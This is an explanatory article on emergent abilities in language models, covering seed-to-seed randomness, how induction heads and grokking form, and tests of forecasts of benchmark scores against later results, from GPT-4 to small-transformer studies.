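The average score rises by 17 points at each step, but a researcher who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5% or 90%. There is a 54% chance that these scores show a single jump from 5% to 90%, and the size at which it happens is random. There is also a 39% chance that the score drops at least once as the models grow. The most common score at each size also jumps between the small and medium sizes, although the chance of success rises no faster there than anywhere else.

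The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a particular size, while the average score, the share of runs scoring above 20%, and the average score of those runs all rose more gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly became possible. Zhao and colleagues interpret this step as reaching the minimum capacity that the skill requires. There was a real threshold, but it came at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded.

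On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Successful runs improved steadily with width, but the average dipped because runs at intermediate widths were less likely to succeed. Some of the U-shaped curves that other researchers have found in language models could have the same cause, but checking this would require many runs at each size.

### Clusters that persist under a continuous metric

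Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the models with a continuous metric. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer and averaged these losses over the test, and the runs still formed clusters.

To test larger models without training each one from scratch, the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU exam. They report 80 reinitializations for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some results.

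When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce a valid answer. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so at 10%.

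The clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam answers, sometimes including groups that were not visible in accuracy. But the distribution of overall training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. Runs that are equivalent under a scaling law could therefore differ in whether they could take the exam at all. The experiment mainly measured whether a damaged model relearned the answer format, so it is weaker evidence about how models acquire knowledge.

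Neither side of the dispute over metrics can easily explain these findings. Runs of the same size differed sharply even on a continuous metric, which should have shown steady improvement if jumps came only from all-or-nothing scoring. Some smaller models had already learned to add, which is hard to square with the opposing view that a jump marks the size at which a model becomes able to learn a skill. A jump in a single curve could simply mean that one run failed and the next succeeded.

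A forecaster therefore has to predict both the chance that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will do. A few small models may not be enough to estimate that chance. If one run in five succeeds at a certain size, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all fail and the skill will seem absent. The problem is less serious at sizes where nearly every run succeeds, but on the addition task some runs failed even at the largest sizes tested.

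Chance can also determine which of two abilities a model acquires. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With one mixture of training sentences, networks with three layers applied the English rule about 70% of the time. Most networks with six layers applied it every time, but some never did. The larger networks were each more consistent, but it was harder to predict what a given one would do.

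### How an induction head works

Repeated runs can show that luck matters, but researchers have to examine the network itself to find out what the successful models have learned. One of the most closely studied mechanisms is the induction head, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

An attention head is a component of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head uses this to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. The opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, mentions "the Dursleys" several times, and a model might read the name as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" appears again, the model can predict "urs" as follows:

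1. In an early layer, a different head, called a previous-token head, has copied information about each token to the position after it. The model's internal representation of "urs" therefore includes the fact that "D" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the new "D" with this stored information. It finds a match at "urs" and gives that position most of its attention.
3. The head copies "urs" to the output, which makes it more probable as the next token.

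The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred together in training, so an induction head is a small algorithm rather than a table of memorized phrases. In a standard transformer, an induction head needs at least two layers because its matching step uses the output of the previous-token head in an earlier layer.

### What happens when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability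 at the 500th token as at the 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss fell unusually fast, leaving a visible bump in the curve. The models became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. One would expect this kind of mistake from a mechanism that copies earlier patterns.

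Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers altered the models to test whether induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning. One-layer models normally form no induction heads and show no jump. When the researchers changed the design so that a head could find a token by matching the token before it, one-layer models showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. They also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

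The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers did not run these removal tests on them, and they trained each model only once. They also had only about 15 checkpoints from each run, so the two changes could have happened at somewhat different times. They suggest that other mechanisms involving several heads may form in the same period and account for part of the improvement.

### Why the change is sudden, and what sets its timing

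In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the change is sudden. They showed a two-layer transformer two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then asked it to label another example of one of those characters. For a long time, the network picked one of the two labels but was right only half the time. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

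The researchers trained the network again with some of its operations fixed in their final form from the start. When only one part of the mechanism was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly. They identified three parts that had to work together: passing information from one token to the next, matching the new character to the earlier one, and copying the earlier character's label to the output.

A simple multiplication shows why three gradual processes can combine into a sudden one. Let a, b and c measure how well each part works, from 0 to 1, and let overall performance be their product. Improving a by a small amount improves performance by b × c times that amount. That factor is 0.01 when the other two parts are at 0.1 and 0.81 when they are at 0.9, so improving one part during training helps little until the others work well. Okawa and colleagues found a similar effect with concepts in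 images, but here the multiplied quantities are parts of a known mechanism.

Knowing the parts also helped explain delays in forming the mechanism. Using more kinds of character slowed learning of the matching part, while more labels slowed the copying part. Each part formed much faster when the others were already in place. Singh and colleagues suggest researchers could therefore test how new data would affect the timing without waiting for the full mechanism to form.

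For induction heads in language models, there is already a formula for the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of text sequences that a model processes before each update of its parameters (B) and the number of tokens in each sequence (C). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

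574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this comes to 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates. Predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds gave similar results. The researchers fitted the formula to completed runs, so a harder test would be to publish a prediction for a new setup before training begins.

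They also asked which kinds of text lead a model to form induction heads. They generated artificial text and controlled how often a token recurred within a passage and how reliably the same token followed it each time. When recurrences made up 10% of the tokens, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it did so only 10% or 20% of the time. A statistical property of the training text was therefore enough to predict whether induction heads would form.

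The effect of longer text is less settled. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues, however, found that longer sequences reduced the number of updates needed. They discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that longer sequences provide more text per update and more repetitions, but also make it harder to find the right earlier token.

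### Gradual progress beneath grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples that comes long after a network has learned its training examples perfectly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

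The researchers then worked out how the finished network added. It placed each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It did this with a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113

For every possible answer c, it then calculated cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct. A single value of k cannot reliably identify the correct answer. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network added the results for five values of k, so that only the correct answer scored highly on all of them. Removing any one of these five frequencies made the network worse, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it.

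Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it had formed at each checkpoint. One measure was the loss when they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output. Another was the loss on the training sums when they removed only those five. A network that relies on memorized answers should do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers. From then until about 9,400, its ordinary scores hardly moved, but both measures showed it gradually coming to rely on the circular method. The sudden improvement came between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorized answers. This happened because training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and the circular method needed smaller parameters than memorization did. Without weight decay or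 a similar pressure, the network never grokked.

A jump in a test score can therefore hide thousands of steps of steady progress. But the researchers could measure this progress only because they already had a finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

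The mechanism led to new predictions in later work. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and others (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a general one that weight decay favors. They used this explanation to predict two effects, then confirmed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorizing when researchers continue its training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement is only partial. The predictions were about new training runs, though on tasks whose solution the researchers already understood.

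Grokking may be a poor analogy for language model pre-training. The network in this experiment saw the same few thousand sums 40,000 times, whereas Olsson and colleagues' models never saw the same text twice. Another difference is that induction heads lower the training loss when they form, while in grokking the training loss is already close to zero when test accuracy jumps.

### Moving learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

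*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used repeated training runs and also examined the network's internals. It covered ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The researchers counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability, and looked for the first checkpoint where it did.

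They tested four simple abilities:

- **Copying:** repeating a string, such as the numbers from 1 to 9, that has just appeared in full.
- **In-context repetition:** completing a word from its first part, after the whole word has appeared earlier.
- **Pattern completion:** giving the next number in a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** choosing "Mary" to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

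On all four tasks, including copying (the repetition task described earlier), when models learned the task varied with the seed, and larger models learned earlier on average. Indirect object identification was the hardest, and even models of around 124 million parameters often could not do it by the end of training.

The researchers also tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous metric. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise. But for most of the run the checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about two billion tokens) apart, so it may have been gradual within that interval.

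To find the cause, they compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded how each attention head in the later model distributed its attention over the preceding tokens. They then replaced the attention patterns in the earlier model with those from the later model, one head at a time and without changing any parameters, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

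This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model therefore failed mainly because it attended to the wrong tokens, and it could already do much of the rest of the task. In the copying task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, much like the two parts of an induction head. Changing more heads had a larger effect, so the ability did not depend on any single head.

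This is good evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed only the attention patterns. But a positive result was more likely because they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. Models could learn to solve different examples of one task at different times, although the examples tended to rely on some of the same heads. For the copying task in the largest model, the heads that mattered for two examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random.

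The timing in the Pythia experiment was random, whereas the formula for induction heads gave similar results across seeds and did not depend on model size. These findings may differ because the studies measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the first rise in the attention score of the best induction head, while the Pythia experiment measured when the model first gave the right answer to a particular prompt. The components of an ability may therefore be easier to predict than the moment when they work together well enough to produce a correct answer.

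The experiment also needed a later checkpoint that already had the ability, so researchers could not have used it to forecast the ability before it appeared. To make a forecast from an internal precursor, they would have to recognize the precursor without knowing the final mechanism.

### Why some attention patterns take longer to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to compare with the one a model learned, so the Pythia researchers built two artificial tasks in which they knew exactly where the network should attend.

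In one experiment, the network read a row of 16 random bits and had to produce a second row. Each bit of the second row depended on whether three particular bits of the first contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network learned which three bits determined another output bit. When the researchers biased the network's attention toward the right bits, the flat periods disappeared and it learned the task almost at once.

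With rows of 16 bits, the task was hardest when each output bit depended on about half of the first row. This may be partly because there are more possible patterns, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16 but only 560 ways to choose three. Networks could learn every version of the task with rows of eight bits, but with 32 bits they learned almost none except those in which each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

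The other task used cellular automata with four colors and 256 possible rules. The network had to work out from earlier rows which rule was in use and then apply it. The correct attention pattern covered only three neighboring cells in the row above. As the rows got longer, learning changed from gradual to abrupt. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention toward the correct cells, the initial flat period lasted only about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

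The same underlying skill can therefore appear gradually, suddenly or not at all, depending on how hard it is to find the relevant information. This may also explain why larger models learn such skills earlier. Adding attention heads improved performance on both tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. But adding layers made networks worse at the task with random bits, so parameter count alone would not have predicted the result.

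Developers may also be able to change when an ability forms. In a small experiment with four seeds, models trained on artificial data before ordinary text tended to acquire in-context repetition earlier, but the artificial data had no consistent benefit for completing numbered lists.

### From simple skills to broad abilities

These interventions are strong evidence about causes in small models, because the ability declined when researchers removed a mechanism or appeared early when they supplied the missing part. But the Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes the abilities as relatively elementary. It is still unclear whether the same explanation applies to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

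In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measured how well 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, could learn a task from ten worked examples in the prompt. They then disabled either each model's induction heads or its "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task.

In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving function vector heads intact did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads made the models much worse. Studying only the smallest model would have given a misleading picture of how the larger ones learn from examples.

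Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to the choice of metric. Induction heads mattered more for the metric used in the earlier study, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Many function vector heads also began as induction heads and changed later in training. The sudden formation of induction heads may therefore be an early step toward learning from examples rather than the mechanism a large model eventually uses.

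How predictable a broad ability is also depends on how many separate skills it involves and whether they appear independently. If a test score is the average of 100 skills, each with an independent 50% chance of appearing by the end of training, the score will usually fall within 10 points of 50%, even though nobody can predict which skills a given model will have. But if every question also depends on one shared skill, the whole score can depend on whether that skill happens to appear. This happened in the Qwen2.5 experiment, where a model that had not relearned the answer format scored close to zero whatever other skills it had. To know which case applies to an ability such as writing software, researchers would have to identify the skills it depends on and test whether they appear independently. None of these experiments did that for a large model.

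## Forecasts of capabilities tested against later results

Developers must decide whether to train a large model before anyone knows which skills its abilities will depend on. Several groups have therefore tried to forecast test scores from results they already had, then compared the forecasts with the actual scores. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for making such forecasting a research field.

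Researchers test forecasts in two ways. For an advance forecast, they record a prediction before the result exists. For a held-out test, they take existing results for many models, fit a curve to the weaker models and check it against the stronger ones. Held-out tests are cheaper and can cover more models, but the researchers can already see the results they are predicting. If they try 20 unrelated formulas, and each has a 10% chance of landing close to the held-out scores by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

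### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems marked by running the model's code. It fitted a power law to the results of much smaller models and extended it to GPT-4. Those models used about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

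OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the model's chance of solving each problem. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model is useful. But the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI also found that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

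The same report describes a task on which earlier models did worse as they grew but GPT-4 did better. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities. The paper also puts the gap in compute at more than 10,000 times, not 1,000. The GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that at least one useful ability was predictable from far smaller models. It can't show how common such abilities are, because outsiders don't know how many other forecasts OpenAI tried.

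### Measuring success rates close to zero

Hu and colleagues tried to make the same kind of forecast in public. An ordinary test allows one or a few attempts at each question, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts usually gets the same score as one that never succeeds. The researchers instead had each small model answer a question repeatedly until it was right once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts. If the second right answer came on attempt 5,000, the estimate would be 0.04%.

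They then fitted a curve to each question across models of different sizes, extended the curves to a larger model and averaged the results. The shape of the curve comes from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, then

Success rate ≈ e^(−c / N^α)

where c and α are fitted to the data. Suppose two models succeed 0.001% and 0.1% of the time. The negative logarithm of the success rate has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9, which is 60% of its previous value. If each further increase in size by the same factor has the same effect, the next three models should succeed 1.6%, 8% and 22% of the time. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both have scored zero, leaving no trend to extend.

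Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it. They did this for two series of models, one trained on code and the other on code mixed with general text.

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code series) | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
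| HumanEval (mixed series) | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Date Understanding (mixed series) | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed series) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's summary gives only the 0.05% figure, which is the best of the four. A simpler version, with one curve for each whole test, was off by 9% to 21%. Even so, these are good predictions of scores that a normal test would barely detect. They extrapolate only a little, since the largest model had just 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest, and none of the abilities had become reliable enough to be useful.

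The method also works less well on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which hides an improvement in its real ability from, say, 0.01% to 0.1%.

On five of another set of eight tasks, Hu and colleagues found that success rates rose faster than their formula allows. The other three tasks had too few measurable scores to tell. Each task gave the model examples that followed an unusual pattern and asked it to continue them. If each reasoning step follows the formula, the need for several steps can't explain the acceleration. It would instead slow progress on the whole task, because the hardest step eventually determines how fast the success rate rises.

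Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network contains two mechanisms for the task. One produces most of the successes in small models, while the other improves faster and produces most of them in larger models. If so, a curve fitted to small models mostly describes the first mechanism. A two-mechanism formula does fit the scores better, but this is weak evidence because the formula has four adjustable values instead of two. They also fitted the curves to existing scores rather than predicting new ones.

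### Fine-tuning small models to find a coming threshold

A different method is needed when every available model still performs at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a particular task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models could do the task after fine-tuning. More fine-tuning data moved the threshold to still weaker models.

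They used this pattern to estimate the threshold for models without fine-tuning:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that score at about the level of chance when given a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data from the task. The most informative amounts are small, often a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount, find the pre-training loss at which accuracy starts to rise.
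4. Fit a curve to these thresholds and extend it down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

The curve is E = k × (log D)^a + C, where E is the threshold, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are fitted.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks, which were MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical. They also left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early they could predict the threshold. The method worked with about a quarter of the compute needed to pass the threshold on MMLU and the mathematics problems, and with about half on the other two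 benchmarks.

The test was held-out, but Snell and colleagues compared different versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks, so errors on a new benchmark could be larger. A margin of 0.1 is also wider than it sounds, because by their conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 family, 0.15 separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion. But many of their errors were much smaller than 0.1.

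That conversion comes from the paper's only advance forecast. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. After fine-tuning the models on APPS, Snell and colleagues predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

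They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that would otherwise happen later in pre-training, or bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use. They warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

### Predicting one score from several others

Most research groups can't afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. Compute doesn't predict ability well across families, because some developers get much better models than others from the same amount, so the researchers looked for a common measure of ability.

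The analysis began with each model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis then combined the scores into a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second sum, which emphasized mathematics and coding, and a third, which mainly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within a family of models, the first sum rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

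Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's score on a new task by fitting an S-shaped curve that related the score to the three sums. They usually fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and tested it on 30 that used more. The targets included four tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were much more accurate than ones based on compute, and they often located the steep part of the curve even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. In a separate test, the method predicted GPT-4's overall score on tasks for AI agents from the scores of weaker models.

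They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released in the meantime, including a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta. They report that the formulas remained accurate. This is better evidence than the held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't exist yet.

However, the inputs include the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks. A developer can use the method to infer that a model with certain scores in mathematics and programming will probably be good at unscrambling words. To forecast this before training the model, the developer would first have to predict those scores from compute, which would add another source of error.

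### What the loss leaves out on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests pose a further problem for forecasts based on loss. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. This can matter even when there are only two options.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra and Sydney as answers. A model divides its probability among these two answers and other words it could write. The table shows two scenarios for three models of increasing size. The probability of Canberra is the same in both scenarios, but the probability of Sydney differs.

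| Model | Canberra | Loss on Canberra | Sydney, scenario A | Mark in A | Sydney, scenario B | Mark in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 3.91 | 1% | right | 3% | wrong |
| Medium | 10% | 2.30 | 15% | wrong | 12% | wrong |
| Large | 30% | 1.20 | 20% | right | 40% | wrong |

The loss falls steadily in both scenarios, but the answer is marked right, then wrong, then right again in scenario A, and wrong throughout in scenario B. A continuous score also fails to track the loss. Canberra's share of the probability given to the two options is 67%, 40% and 60% in scenario A, and 40%, 45% and 43% in scenario B. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on Canberra would not predict either sequence.

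The probabilities of right and wrong answers can rise together. If a model learns that the answer to a question is an Australian city, it will give more probability to Canberra, the right answer, and also to Sydney, a wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tended to rise together as compute increased. They suggest that forecasters could fit a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they did not show that this would work. HumanEval avoids the problem because it does not list wrong answers that compete with the right one.

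### How often forecasts of test scores work

The successful cases could be unrepresentative, because researchers choose which benchmarks to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a simple formula based on the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

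The trend could also depend on choices that seem unimportant. Researchers who compare models trained on different text have to measure their loss on some common text. Lourie and colleagues compared two training collections on a test of answering questions in conversation. One collection looked better when they measured the loss on web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on the same ten tasks. The trends differed on three tasks, including a test of common sense on which scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options.

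Some tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable. A jump that follows an S-shaped curve counts as a failure here, but the method of Ruan and colleagues might predict it. Lourie and colleagues say that their results describe current practice, which may improve.

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, got better results a few months later by predicting scores directly from compute, without forecasting the loss first. Their formula is

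−log(score) = A / C^α

where C is compute and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. This is the same curve that Hu and colleagues used, with compute in place of parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counted as zero.

The team fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, methods that first predicted the loss and then converted it to a score had errors about three times as large. The team attributes this to mistakes in the first step growing in the second.

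Six of the 12 benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the forecasts for those were off by 3 points or less. The problem with wrong answers therefore doesn't rule out good short-range forecasts of a total score, even if scores on individual questions are erratic.

These results conflict less with those of Lourie and colleagues than they first appear to. The Apple team used a single training recipe and 12 popular benchmarks, and left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. The team's formula can predict how a score will rise after it starts rising, but not when it will first rise above chance. Models that the team trained only on general web text remained at chance in mathematics and programming, so a forecast holds only for the mixture of training text it was based on.

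The table compares the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Target | Inputs | Compute of target relative to models used | Error | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Success at programming | Scores of smaller models | 1,000 times or more | Small, by OpenAI's account | Advance |
| Hu and colleagues | Success rates on three tests | Repeated attempts by smaller models | About 2.6 times | 0.05% to 19% of the score | Advance, by their account |
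| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which guessing ends | Fine-tuned small models | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Less than 0.1 in loss | Held-out |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on new tasks | The model's scores on other tests | Varies by model | Much smaller than when using compute | Held-out, then advance |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | Compute and scores of smaller models | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average | Held-out |

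Except for the GPT-4 forecast, the forecasts based on smaller models predict the abilities of models trained with less than seven times as much compute. Snell and colleagues say that their own results fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold gap in compute, and that high-stakes decisions may need that much warning. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, since OpenAI predicted an ability that its small models already had to some degree.

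Poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, may explain some of the failures. One such setting is how much to adjust the parameters at each step. *Small-Scale Experiments*, published in October 2026, examined how scaling laws depend on these settings. In models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the researchers saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings.

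But that result concerns loss rather than ability. In the same study, scaling laws fitted to independent sets of runs agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because small models give very uncertain estimates of the lowest achievable loss. The link between loss and ability also breaks if developers change the training text, and the researchers conclude that small experiments then have limited power to predict large-scale outcomes.

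### Forecasting an ability during a training run

All these forecasts extend a pattern in scores without using the mechanism that produces those scores. Induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding where it occurred before, offer a way to do better because researchers know what has to form first. Aoyama and colleagues' formula already uses the batch size and the length of the text sequences to predict when induction heads appear. They varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences and the length from 4 to 2,048 tokens, and no induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. But the formula gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it can't predict which random seeds will produce induction heads early or late.

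Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict this difference between seeds by watching for a previous-token head, which an induction head needs to find a match. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and regularly checked how strongly any head in the first layer attended to the previous token. When this score reached 0.10, Howe forecast that the ability would soon appear. A model counted as having the ability when its loss was at least 2 lower on a repeated random sequence than on a new one, which means it gave each correct token about seven times as much probability.

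The 30 models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. The order of the warnings almost exactly matched the order in which the models succeeded (a rank correlation of 0.977). Howe used half the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it was correct for all 15 of the others. A single forecast covering all 30 models would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps.

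A fall in the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps because it detected the change as it happened. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that a forecast is useful, and Howe also reports the warning time.

Howe then recorded the final rule before training new models. The rule was that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the warning. This was correct for all 10 runs in a blind test with wider networks and less repetitive text, and for 9 of 10 runs in another with a new artificial language. Each test also included three runs in which Howe had made the ability impossible to learn, and the rule gave no false alarms on them.

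These blocked runs are needed to check for false alarms, because a warning that always went off would never miss anything. Howe blocked the ability either by removing all repetition from the training text or by giving the network only one layer. In the original language, previous-token heads did not form without repetition, so nothing could trigger a false alarm. Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, which made a previous-token head useful even to a model that could not learn induction. As Howe had predicted, the simple rule gave false alarms on all 10 blocked runs.

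A new rule gave a warning only if the model had a previous-token head and had also begun to do slightly better on repeated text. It produced no false alarms on the 10 blocked runs. On 10 runs that did learn induction, the median warning came 1,900 steps in advance.

The 975-step delay also depended on how Howe trained the models. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. In a retrospective analysis of 80 runs, Howe found that the warning usually came about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a prediction that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This prediction was correct in all five runs of a further blind test. The test was easier, though, because the predicted range was wider. A warning at step 5,000 would give a range from 5,550 to 6,800, about four times as wide as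 the earlier intervals.

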